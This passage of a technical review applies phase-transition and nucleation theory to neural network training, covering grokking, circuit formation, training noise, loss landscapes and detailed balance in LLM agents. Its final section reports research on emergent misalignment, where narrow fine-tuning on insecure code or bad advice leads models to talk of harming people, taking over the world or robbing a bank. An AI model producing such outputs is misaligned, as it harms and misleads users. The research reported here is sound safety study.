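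It is also unclear how far this explains grokking. The delay appeared only when the experimenters started the network in the trap, and the network with random starting weights needed 10 epochs. Networks that grok also start from random weights, so something in ordinary training would have to trap them. The main runs also showed no large gap between training and test error. Ersoy and Wiesner produced such a gap by starting a network in the trap and training it on only 25 examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But a linear network cannot memorise noisy examples, so this reproduces the late generalisation without the memorising. Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that memorising may not be essential to grokking, and they cite similar transitions in nonlinear networks as a sign that the mechanism is general.

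### Is the memorising state metastable?

Two earlier studies reached opposite answers. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argued that grokking is a first-order transition, like water freezing, in which two distinct states exchange stability. They analysed networks trained to equilibrium with added random noise. In one of their two models, a "teacher" rule generates the data, and the order parameter Φ measures how closely a neuron's weights match the teacher's. The probability of finding a neuron at Φ is proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs and S acts as the energy.

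With little data, S has a single lowest valley at Φ = 0, where the neurons do not match the teacher. As the amount of data grows, new valleys near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become as deep as the one at Φ = 0. In the theory, grokking starts when some neurons settle in the new valleys while others remain near zero. Measurements on ensembles of 200 trained networks agreed well with the predictions, especially for larger networks.

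Rubin and colleagues call the neurons that have switched "droplets", but they note that the word has no spatial meaning here. No droplet grows by converting its neighbours, and the barrier between the valleys rises in proportion to d. Their theory also describes equilibrium, so it predicts which state is favoured for a given amount of data, noise or network width, but not how long a training run would take to reach that state.

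In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for the barrier directly, in a one-layer transformer like those in which researchers first saw grokking. They trained the network on half of all possible examples of addition and two harder formulas, all modulo 67. They treated the training loss as the energy and estimated an entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that give a particular combination of training loss and test accuracy. A barrier between memorising and generalising would appear either as a rise in the loss or, if few weight settings lie on the route between them, as a dip in the entropy.

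They found neither in the two tasks that showed grokking, and the network never learned the third. The test accuracy of a typical network at a given loss also changed smoothly as the loss fell, whereas a first-order transition requires a jump. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memorising state is not metastable and compare it with glass. Glass forms when a liquid cools so fast that its molecules slow down before they can form a crystal, and it then slowly shifts towards a more stable arrangement. Similarly, training quickly brings the network to a region of very low loss, where the slope that guides further changes is almost flat. When they trained a network with an optimiser they designed, which adds noise and explores more widely, it learned modular addition with almost no delay between memorising and generalising.

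This is direct evidence against a barrier in that network, but it doesn't rule one out. The entropy map has only two coordinates, loss and test accuracy, and weight settings on opposite sides of a barrier can have the same values of both. The two studies also used different networks and data. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the findings disagree, and both results could be correct for the cases studied.

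The distinction matters for prediction because a relaxing glass makes progress that one might measure, while a supercooled liquid does not. One could tell the two apart, though neither study tried this, by copying a network in the memorising state many times, training each copy on different random batches, and recording when each generalises. Repeating this at several noise levels would show whether the waiting time depends exponentially on the noise.

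### Waiting for the missing parts of a circuit

In *The Kinetics of Training*, independent researcher Dong (2026) applies the nucleation model to abilities that appear suddenly in language models. Dong studies circuits, which are sets of attention heads that together produce an ability. A head is one of several copies of the self-attention mechanism that run in parallel in a layer, and each copy weights tokens differently. Dong proposes that the last missing parts of a circuit have to form at the same time. A circuit missing just one part does nothing to reduce the loss, so training does not favor preserving partial progress.

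If each missing part is in place by chance a fraction p of the time, then K of them are in place together a fraction p^K of the time. With p written as e^(−b), the net rate at which circuits form is

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−bK) − D.

| Symbol | In a network | Nearest counterpart in a liquid |
|---|---|---|
| N | heads still free to take on a missing part | places where a bubble could start |
| ν | how often training makes an attempt | how often fluctuations occur |
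| σ(c) | effect of the share c of training data that rewards the ability | drive |
| e^(−bK) | chance that all K missing parts align together | exp(−E_c/T) |
| D | loss of partly or fully formed circuits | bubbles that shrink |

The main test used a task with no partial credit. A small transformer reads random zeros and ones and has to report whether the digits at K specific positions have an odd or even sum. Knowing all but one of those digits still gives only a 50% chance of being right. Adding one more position made the transformer take at least 11 times as long to learn the task.

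Dong then built some of the parts in advance, by training the model on easier versions of the task, and timed how long it took to complete the circuit. The experiment covered circuits of two to five parts, with 8 to 16 runs for each combination of circuit size and number of missing parts. When three parts were missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one. When four parts were missing, the medians also agreed to within about a third. The wait thus seems to depend on how many parts are missing and not on the size of the finished circuit. But the estimates are rough. With three parts missing, each 95% interval spans at least 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of circuit size.

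Dong's circuit gives no benefit until its last part is in place, so its barrier comes from the low probability of having all the parts at once, rather than from a surface, as in a droplet. Two other features of nucleation do apply to the circuit. Parts already in place shorten the wait, as a speck of dust does in water. Where formation was rare, its rate also rose slightly more than in proportion to the number of heads in the model. The number of free heads is therefore a rough counterpart of volume, which weights otherwise lack.

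The distribution of waiting times changed with the height of the barrier. Dong trained 60 copies of the model for each setting and summarised the spread in a shape parameter, which is 1 for a memoryless wait and larger for a more regular one. It was about 220 for the easiest setting, so the runs differed by only about 7%, and fell to 1.2 and 1.3 for the two hardest. The same type of model can learn on a predictable schedule when the barrier is low and at almost completely unpredictable times when it is high. In the hard cases, the fit allows for an initial delay before the constant rate begins, similar to the flat start of the Trento superfluid's survival curve.

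The theory requires memoryless waiting times, but observing them does not prove the theory. The rate law also assumes that, before a circuit forms, training explores the model's current state so thoroughly that how the model reached it no longer matters. Nobody has proved this property, called mixing, for transformers in training. Dong acknowledges this, and also argues that ordinary training noise does not qualify as a temperature, contrary to what Ersoy and Wiesner's fit assumes.

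### Drive, delay and lost opportunities

In Dong's account, the drive comes from the training data. To study this, Dong continued training Pythia, a family of openly published language models with copies saved throughout their training, on a mix of ordinary text and passages that repeat themselves. These passages reward induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. In a model with 70 million weights, induction appeared in none of the 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% of the data or less, but in four of the five runs at 28%. Larger batches did not produce induction below the threshold, even though they supplied up to eight times as much text in total.

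A second experiment suggests why. In a small test model, Dong let a circuit form and then cut the share of data that rewarded it. With 2% left, all eight circuits survived further training, but with none left, all eight decayed and accuracy fell to chance within 200 steps. The threshold therefore resembles a melting point, below which the new state is unstable, rather than a spinodal, where the old state would cease to exist. Above the threshold, the wait shortened as a power of the distance from it, with an exponent of about 0.62. The droplet formula puts the drive inside an exponential, so the resemblance to classical nucleation is only partial.

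Delaying training on induction also made it less likely to succeed. When Dong trained the 70-million-weight model on plain text first, the model later took longer to learn induction. The time rose from 506 steps to 1,108 after 600 steps of plain text, and to 1,115 after 1,200. After 3,600 steps of plain text, the model failed to learn induction in a further 4,400 steps. Over the same period, its loss on held-out text fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal the problem.

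Dong attributes this to heads that become fixed in patterns useful for plain text, which lowers N. To test the explanation, Dong reset only the weights that determine where the heads attend, and all six models could learn induction again. Resetting the weights that determine what the heads pass on helped none of the six. The nucleation rate here can therefore decline as training goes on.

Dong withdrew several results, and two of the withdrawals affect how to interpret the rest. The first involved a task in which the model had to add K earlier tokens. For K of 3 or more, the model had found a shortcut that required only two of them, so its learning times did not measure the effect of additional parts. The hardest settings in the waiting-time test came from this task. They still show memoryless waiting, but for an unknown number of parts. Dong also withdrew the assumption that each free head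 becomes occupied at a constant rate, along with a prediction based on it, because the measured rate fell about fifteenfold as heads filled up.

The evidence covers two families of language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and some of the tests had only two or three runs. Some of the evidence for real models is also indirect. When Dong disabled a single essential head in a newly formed circuit, a median of 17% of the ability remained, compared with the 50% to 83% expected if each part contributed its share. Disabling a head outside the circuit had no effect. This shows that a working circuit needs all its parts, but not that the parts had to arrive together.

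The barriers in real models also appear to be low. Dong estimates b at about 0.23 for Pythia, so each additional part multiplies the wait by only about 1.26, compared with at least 11 in the odd-or-even task. Dong's explanation is that many parts of a real circuit are useful by themselves and form early, leaving only a small final step to chance.

### How predictable is the moment of arrival?

Induction depends on two heads. One attends to the token just before the current one, and the other uses this information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The first head forms earlier, so this precursor can serve as a warning. From five Pythia models, Dong calculated that induction arrives at 1.241 times the training step at which the precursor does. The same ratio predicted when induction would arrive in six other models with a median error of 5%, and all six predictions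 were within 25%. Five of these models were Pythias trained on a deduplicated version of the same data, and the sixth was a larger Pythia. In OLMo, a model from another family, the ratio was 1.244.

The ratio gives a fairly late warning, because the precursor appears after about four fifths of the total time has passed. A 5% error in the arrival step is therefore about a quarter of the remaining wait. A memoryless wait usually differs from its average by more than that, so the remaining wait in these models seems fairly regular, which fits their low barriers. Dong found memoryless waiting in small models with high barriers and accurate predictions of the arrival step in real models with low barriers, and it would be a mistake to expect both in the same case.

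Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found much less regular timing. They examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten versions of each size that started from different random weights. One of their tests checked whether a model could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Versions of the same size learned this at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller ones had not learned it by the end. All ten versions at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

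When the ability appeared, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one. This recovered most of the ability, so the earlier copy had lacked it mainly because those attention patterns were missing. The finding agrees with Dong's view that heads have to fall into place, and with the idea that having several in place together matters.

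Random arrival times do not by themselves show that noise carried these models over a barrier, because models with different starting weights could learn at different times even without noise in training. Separating these explanations requires many runs that start from the same weights but use different random batches. Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped networks come closest to this test, though they are far simpler than a language model.

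The precursor results are compatible with random timing, although Dong describes them as a direct counterexample. A precursor can indicate when an ability will appear within a run even if the precursor itself appears at a different time in each run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) is a more serious challenge to random timing. It gives a formula that uses the batch size and the length of the training texts to predict when induction heads form. For each of six combinations of these settings, three runs with different random seeds gave closely similar times, so the settings mattered far more than chance. Chance may matter most when a model is barely large enough for an ability, since the failures in Baherwani and colleagues' number test were all among the smaller models.

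### "Nucleation" without a barrier

Some studies also use the word without measuring an escape. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) use it for a change during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of good answers. They gave 15 tasks, such as choosing a random digit, to two families of models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. For each task, they started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from formal to playful, and collected 2,000 answers for each opening.

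Before fine-tuning, the mix of answers depended heavily on the opening. Afterwards, every opening gave nearly the same mix, which closely matched the one the original model had produced for a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues call that original mix the seed distribution and compare it to the seed from which a crystal grows. Later training on preferences between answers shifted still more of the probability onto the seed's most common answers.

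The collapse is well documented, but the study does not measure a barrier or a rate. For each family, it compares four saved models: the original, one after supervised fine-tuning and two from later stages. With only one model on each side of the collapse, the comparison cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a steady decline, and it provides no waiting times to analyse. The researchers also did not vary the noise in training. They identified the seed afterwards by searching for the original distribution closest to the fine-tuned ones. That search would always have returned some seed, so the evidence lies in how close the match was.

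One result from Samanta and colleagues suggests that chance may have little effect on the outcome. A seed found in the original OLMo 2 model also predicted the answers Tulu 3 settled on after fine-tuning, although the two models were trained separately. Similar fine-tuning examples may drive different models towards the same answers without any rare event. The researchers leave open whether a model can stay in a metastable state during fine-tuning, keeping its varied answers as supercooled water stays liquid.

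## Why learned systems have no single barrier height

For a supercooled liquid, the barrier divided by the temperature largely determines how long the old state lasts. This holds because the liquid tends toward lower energy, its thermal noise is equally strong in every direction and configuration, and its energy landscape stays fixed until it changes state. A neural network in training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the height of a barrier no longer determines how long the network stays behind it. This may be one reason why Ersoy and Wiesner's two figures for the same barrier, 0.003 and 0.15, are so far apart.

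### Training as drift plus noise

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review the usual way to write stochastic gradient descent as a physical process. When the learning rate η is small, the weights θ approximately follow

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/m) C(θ)^(1/2) dW.

The first term is the drift, which moves the weights down the slope of the loss L. The second is the noise. Here m is the batch size, dW is a random push with no preferred direction, and the matrix C(θ) measures how much the next step would vary between training examples in each direction.

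If C were the same in every direction and at every θ, training would settle into a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of finding the weights at θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T) and the temperature T is proportional to η/m. The ordinary rate formula would then apply.

In practice, the noise tends to be strongest where the loss curves most steeply and almost absent where it is flat. Dong cites a case in which the noise acts in only about 1% of the available directions. The noise also depends on the weights, and it stops if a network fits every example perfectly, because no example would then change the weights. Huang and Deng add that the equation leaves out momentum, which most training methods use, and breaks down for large batches.

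### Detailed balance

A system has detailed balance if, in the long run, it passes from any state A to any other state B as often as from B to A:

π(A) P(A→B) = π(B) P(B→A),

where π is the share of time spent in a state and P the chance of a move. Consider a system that usually goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. It may spend a third of its time in each state, so its long-run distribution looks perfectly even, but it keeps circulating. No energy could explain this preference, because every step of the loop would have to go downhill and still end at the starting height.

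In a fluid at equilibrium, the collisions that push a particle around also slow it down, so the strength of the random pushes is tied to the friction by a ratio that depends on temperature, which is called the fluctuation–dissipation relation. Training has no such tie because its noise comes from differences between examples. Huang and Deng describe how the weights can instead reach a steady state in which probability keeps circulating after the loss has stopped changing. Most of the rigorous work on this circulation relies on the approximate equation above, although researchers have found exact long-run distributions for one simple class of linear networks.

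### Six settings that are not temperatures

Dong turned these conditions into a test. To count as a temperature, a source of noise must be equally strong in all directions and independent of the current weights. Noise that meets both conditions produces a Gibbs distribution, and its strength can serve as T in the rate formula.

Dong tested six candidates in small transformers: the noise from random batches, the learning rate, the batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights), and combinations of these corrected for their effect on training speed. None qualified. The power of the batch noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between models that had formed the circuit and models that had not yet formed it. For dropout, the factor was 72. A higher learning rate speeds up training, but once Dong corrected for this, it did not help models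 cross the barrier and made results steadily worse, by a factor of 60.

Dong then added artificial noise of equal strength to all the weights, which meets the definition by construction. The noise only slowed the formation of circuits with a low barrier. For a circuit with a higher barrier, moderate noise shortened the time to formation by 23% to 41%, but too much lengthened it again. Heat should have the same effect when it helps a system over a barrier but also damages what forms on the other side.

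The test is strict because it requires an equilibrium temperature, and Dong accepts that one can define temperature more loosely. Dong's formula for the effect of the artificial noise also gives an equivalent strength of about 0.0005 for ordinary training noise. Batch noise can therefore behave somewhat like a weak temperature in a fit, as it did in Ersoy and Wiesner's network, without meeting the conditions needed to infer a barrier height from the slope.

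Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, warn against treating the learning rate as a temperature, because it scales the drift as well as the noise. They trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with random errors in 5% of the target tokens, and then raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The transformer's updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, while those of a simple linear model fluctuated more, as they would with heating.

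Training also has no fixed energy surface. Because ordinary gradient descent moves in finite steps, it in effect lowers L + (η/4)|∇L|² rather than L itself, where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. Changing the learning rate therefore changes the surface as well as the motion across it.

Thermodynamics gives accurate predictions for some networks. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) defines a temperature from the learning rate and weight decay, for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are multiplied by a constant. Sadrtdinov and colleagues derived a thermodynamic relation from ideal gas theory and confirmed it to within about 3% in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. But *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) obtains the same relation from a symmetry of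 the training process, without assuming detailed balance or a Gibbs distribution, so the agreement does not justify using the temperature in an escape formula.

### The cost of the likeliest way out

Freidlin and Wentzell's theory of rare events replaces barrier height with a quantity that takes account of the noise. It assigns a cost to every path the weights could take out of a valley. Following the drift costs nothing, while moving against it requires an unlikely series of random pushes. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ(θ), the cost of a path, called its action, is

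S = ½ ∫ (v + ∇L)ᵀ Σ(θ)⁻¹ (v + ∇L) dt,

where v is the velocity along the path. The drift alone would give a velocity of −∇L, so v + ∇L is the part that noise has to supply. The factor Σ⁻¹ makes a push expensive in directions where noise is weak. The quasipotential Q is the lowest action of any path between two points, and the expected time to escape grows as exp(Q/η).

With uniform noise, this becomes the ordinary barrier formula. Set Σ to σ² in every direction and use the identity |v + ∇L|² = |v − ∇L|² + 4v·∇L. The integral of v·∇L along a path is simply the total climb ΔL, so

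S = (1/2σ²) ∫ |v − ∇L|² dt + 2ΔL/σ².

The remaining integral cannot be negative, and it is zero for a path that follows the drift's descent in reverse. The minimum action is therefore Q = 2ΔL/σ². The waiting time grows as exp(ΔL/T) with T = ησ²/2, so the exponent depends on the loss only through the height of the pass, ΔL.

Uneven noise changes this. Suppose the loss is g(x) + h(y), so the two directions do not affect each other. The valley has one exit along x, over a pass of height 1, and one along y, over a pass of height 2.

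| Noise variance along x and y | Cost of the lower pass | Cost of the higher pass | Likelier exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 × 1/1 = 2 | 2 × 2/1 = 4 | lower |
| 1 and 4 | 2 × 1/1 = 2 | 2 × 2/4 = 1 | higher |

With a learning rate of 0.2, and ignoring prefactors, uniform noise sends the weights through the lower pass about 22,000 times as often as through the higher one. With non-uniform noise on the same loss surface, they leave through the higher pass about 150 times as often as through the lower one.

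In this example, dividing the climb in each direction by the noise in that direction gives a rescaled surface that still acts as an energy. The likelier exit is the lower pass on that surface, and detailed balance holds. This fails if the loss also contains a term such as xy, which makes the slope in one direction depend on the position in the other. The rescaled slopes then no longer belong to any single surface, and probability circulates.

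Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, extended the theory to training in discrete steps. They proved upper and lower bounds on the average time to reach the lowest loss. Both bounds have the form exp(E/η) to leading order. They tested the result on a function of two variables with three valleys, using 500 runs at each learning rate. A line with the predicted slope fitted the data with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line.

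E depends on the trap that is hardest to escape among those the weights may fall into, and that trap need not lie on the direct route. In the test, some runs first went the wrong way, into a valley deeper than the one they started in, and the time they took to get out made up most of the average time.

The barrier height, ΔL, still limits Q. For two neighbouring valleys, Azizian and colleagues' results place Q between 2ΔL divided by the largest noise variance and 2ΔL divided by the smallest. If those variances differ by a factor of ten, the exponent Q/η might be anywhere from 4 to 40, which corresponds to waits from about 50 steps to more than 10¹⁷.

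The theory also assumes that the noise has some strength in every direction, that extreme pushes are very rare and that the learning rate is small. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with noise that acts in about 1% of directions. Dong lists further gaps between such theorems and real training: batch noise is not vanishingly weak, popular training methods use information from earlier steps, and the landscape changes as training proceeds. In principle, the quasipotential is the right replacement for barrier height, but calculating it for a large model would require knowing the noise along every plausible escape path.

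### When the noise depends on the loss

In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens when noise weakens as the loss falls. They found that for a network trained on squared error, the noise near a minimum is roughly proportional to the loss L, with a variance of about 2hL/m in a direction with curvature h, where m is the batch size.

The quasipotential shows why this matters. A small climb dL costs 2dL divided by the variance, or (m/h) dL/L. Adding up these costs from the bottom of the valley, where the loss is L₀, to the pass, where it is L₁, gives (m/h) ln(L₁/L₀). The escape rate is then proportional to

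(L₁/L₀)^(−m/(ηh)).

Mori and colleagues' full formula adds 1 − n/2 to m/(ηh) in the exponent, where n is the number of strongly curved directions. With or without this term, the rate depends on the ratio of the two losses, not their difference. If the full exponent is −5, a climb from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the rate by a factor of 32, while an equally high climb from 0.01 to 0.11 reduces it by a factor of about 160,000. At zero loss there is no noise and therefore no escape, though the ordinary formula would still predict escape.

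The experiments cover less than the formula does. In larger image classifiers, the noise was proportional to the loss only late in training. To test the escape rate, Mori and colleagues used linear regression, which has no barrier, and a network with ten hidden units that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Because it is hard to tell when a network has crossed a barrier, they measured how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold. This tested how the network climbs, but they did not observe an escape. The times followed a power law, and its exponent matched the theory when n was set to 9, close to their rough estimate of 10.

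Huang and Deng's review shows that researchers still disagree about the noise. Some measurements suggest that very large pushes are much more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. If so, the weights could jump out of a valley in a time that depends mainly on the valley's width. Other researchers attribute the large pushes to noise that varies with the weights or, in language models, to the uneven frequency of words.

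| Noise | What mainly sets the waiting time |
|---|---|
| equal in every direction and at all weights | difference in loss between valley and pass |
| Gaussian but uneven | cost of the cheapest path |
| proportional to the loss | ratio of the losses at pass and valley |
| frequent very large pushes | width of the valley |

### Solutions joined by flat paths

Many trained networks may have hardly any loss barrier between them. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and looked for low-loss paths between them. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two solutions, then adjusted the chain to reduce the loss along it, adding networks wherever the loss between neighbours remained high.

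For a 100-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average training loss was 0.0005 at the solutions and 0.0026 at the highest points of the paths. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3. The error rate on new images rose only from 4.9% to 5.1%. The loss rose more along the paths for small networks and for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.043 to 0.298. These peak losses are upper limits, since a better search might find lower paths.

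Whether this amounts to "essentially no barriers" depends on the noise. A rise of 0.002 is tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, but it is a fivefold increase. Under Mori and colleagues' law, with the exponent of −5 used above, that increase would reduce the escape rate by a factor of about 3,000. They derived the law for squared error, and Draxler and colleagues used a different loss, though Mori and colleagues argue that the proportionality holds more widely.

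Later theory supports the idea that solutions are connected. Huang and Deng cite Nguyen's proof that, in large enough networks with a common type of unit, all the weight settings with the lowest loss form one connected region. However, ordinary training usually stays near one solution.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, offer an explanation. Imagine a valley whose floor is level along y but whose sides become steeper towards the middle of the route. The loss is ½g(y)x², where g(y) is the steepness. Noise keeps the weights moving from side to side, with an average x² of T/g. The loss pushes them along the valley with a force of −½g′(y)x², which averages −(T/2)g′/g. They therefore behave as if the level floor had a height of

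V(y) = (T/2) ln g(y).

The paper gives T ln g(y), which omits the factor of one half from the loss. Di Carlo and colleagues call the resulting hill an entropic barrier. It pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley.

The height of this hill is proportional to T, so T cancels when the rate formula divides the height by the temperature, and more noise does not make the hill easier to cross in the usual way. The difficulty of crossing depends on how much steeper the sides become and in how many directions. If one direction doubles in steepness, the weights spend about 0.7 times as long in that stretch as in an equally long stretch elsewhere. If a hundred directions double, the factor is about 10⁻¹⁵.

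To look for the effect, Di Carlo and colleagues found nearly flat paths between image classifiers and measured the curvature along them. The curvature rose sharply away from both ends. They then started networks partway along a path and trained them, returning them to it every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where this slightly raised the loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made them drift faster, and changing the training method also altered the effect. The barrier therefore depends on both the landscape and the training method.

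Without the repeated correction, the networks left the path in other directions. The experiment therefore shows a force along the path, but it does not show that training is trapped at the path's end. The search method may also favour paths with unusual curvature. A separate test used networks that shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. Longer shared training lowered the loss barrier on the straight line between them, but the rise in curvature persisted. Loss barriers may therefore matter more early in training, and entropic barriers later.

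### Loss does not measure safe behaviour

Even a complete map of the loss would not show which changes in behaviour are dangerous. The loss covers only the training examples, and safe behaviour may depend on situations that are rare or missing there.

Among Draxler and colleagues' larger classifiers, no two solutions for the same design shared more than 70% of their mistakes on new images, although their losses and error rates were nearly the same. The weights could therefore move between such solutions at almost constant loss while the network began to fail on different images. In a related problem, Dong's language model lost the ability to learn induction while its loss on held-out text kept falling.

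Networks that behave identically can also have different barriers. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output unchanged. But Huang and Deng note that this changes the curvature of the loss, and curvature affects the noise. Two models that give the same answer to every question could then have different chances of leaving their current state during further training, and testing their answers would not reveal this.

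The landscape also changes with the data. Dong kept a task and a small transformer the same and varied only the other material in the training mix. When that material was random tokens, an eightfold change in the task's share made no difference to how quickly the circuit formed. When it was 24 copying skills, more than the model had heads for, the circuit formed much more slowly as the task's share fell. A barrier measured on one mix may therefore have a different height on another.

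The same applies to a deployed model when its developer fine-tunes it. New examples define a new loss, and weights that lay at the bottom of a valley under the old loss may now be on a slope. If so, training will move them without any rare event, just as a liquid beyond its spinodal changes phase without one. Giving an agent a new tool, such as access to a payment system, by contrast leaves its weights and training loss unchanged but makes new actions possible.

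### Agents that seem to follow a potential

The best evidence that some learned systems do have an energy comes from agents rather than training. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, treated everything an agent keeps from one step to the next as its state and counted how often it moved from each state to another. If detailed balance holds, a potential V exists such that

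ln[P(f→g)/P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g),

with V in suitable units. Around any closed loop of states, these logarithms must then add up to zero. This gives a test that does not require knowing V.

In one task, a model was given a word whose letters added up to 100, with A counting as 1 and Z as 26, and had to produce another word with the same total. Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on only 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 13, too few to test detailed balance well. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline", and any system with only two states has detailed balance automatically. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words, including 140 loops of three words with observed moves between every pair. The sums around these loops were zero to within sampling error.

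In the other task, an agent that used several models repeatedly rewrote a mathematical formula to fit data. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 moves among 7,484 formulas, and the loop test again agreed with detailed balance. They also fitted a value of V to each formula, and the differences in V correlated at 0.92 with the logarithms of the forward and backward rates.

This is striking because nobody designed the agents to have detailed balance. If it held generally, one could draw an energy landscape for an agent's behaviour and look for the passes in it. But the correlation makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Song and colleagues fitted thousands of separate values to the same moves they used to check the fit, and about two thirds of the formulas had no more than one recorded sample. They also searched for an explicit formula for V, based on features such as a state's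 complexity. The best one had 49 parameters. Of the 9,769 moves with a probability above 5%, about 70% went downhill under this formula and 26% went uphill.

The loop test can also examine only loops in which the agent made every move in both directions. It therefore excludes moves the agent never reversed, which matter most for irreversible change. In both tasks the agent could easily return to an earlier word or formula, but an agent that sends an email, deletes a file or keeps adding to its notes may never be in the same state twice.

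Song and colleagues show in their supplement that detailed balance need not hold when the states have no specific meaning, and they describe the potential V as specific to each task. V reflects which states the models tend to move towards, and these need not be the formulas that fit the data best, let alone the safest actions. They did not measure how long an agent took to leave a state with a low V, so it remains unknown whether V can predict escape times.

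## Sudden change under fine-tuning, and what can be undone

Fine-tuning a finished model acts as a drive, because successive batches move the weights in much the same direction. A strong enough drive removes the barrier, as at a spinodal. Under a weaker drive the barrier remains, and noise determines when the model crosses it. If there was never a barrier, the behaviour changes gradually, although a developer who checks it rarely may see what looks like a jump.

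### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best-known candidate for a flip during fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes talked about harming people or taking over the world. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice that listed robbing a bank first when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

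The effect of fine-tuning on insecure code was hard to study in open models, because even the most affected one gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33%. Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect in 2025 by fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were then misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in all nine models they tried, which had 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

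They also showed how small a change in the weights is enough. If a layer normally turns its input x into Wx, a rank-1 adapter makes it produce

Wx + b(a·x),

where a and b are two learned lists of numbers. The more closely x matches a, the more of b the layer adds. One such adapter, in one layer of a 48-layer model, led to 9.5% misaligned answers after training on the sports advice, 16% on the medical advice and 21.5% on the financial advice. With so few numbers to follow, the researchers could watch the adapter during training. They reported a sharp transition within a narrow range of steps, where the adapter abruptly changed direction.

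The misbehaviour seems to build on something already in the model. OpenAI broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

### Does the model really flip?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on bad financial advice. The model became misaligned, and its adapter turned sharply near step 200, but the turn did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases of training. The adapter's direction kept swinging whether the model was getting better or worse. A sudden turn in the weights is therefore not a dependable sign that behaviour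 is about to change.

The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. They compared each open model with a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's alignment. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so with both random seeds tried, while three did with one seed and seven with neither. The two consistent models were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights.

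The format of the examples may explain part of the conflict with Turner and colleagues, who found the effect in every model, even tiny ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also found that the damage is uneven. For each of 822 user questions, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on that question and its activity on the harmful training examples. The closer the question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, so this figure somewhat overstates the relationship.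 Even so, these models seem to have changed most on questions close to the training examples, whereas a model that had switched as a whole from one state to another should behave badly on distant questions too.

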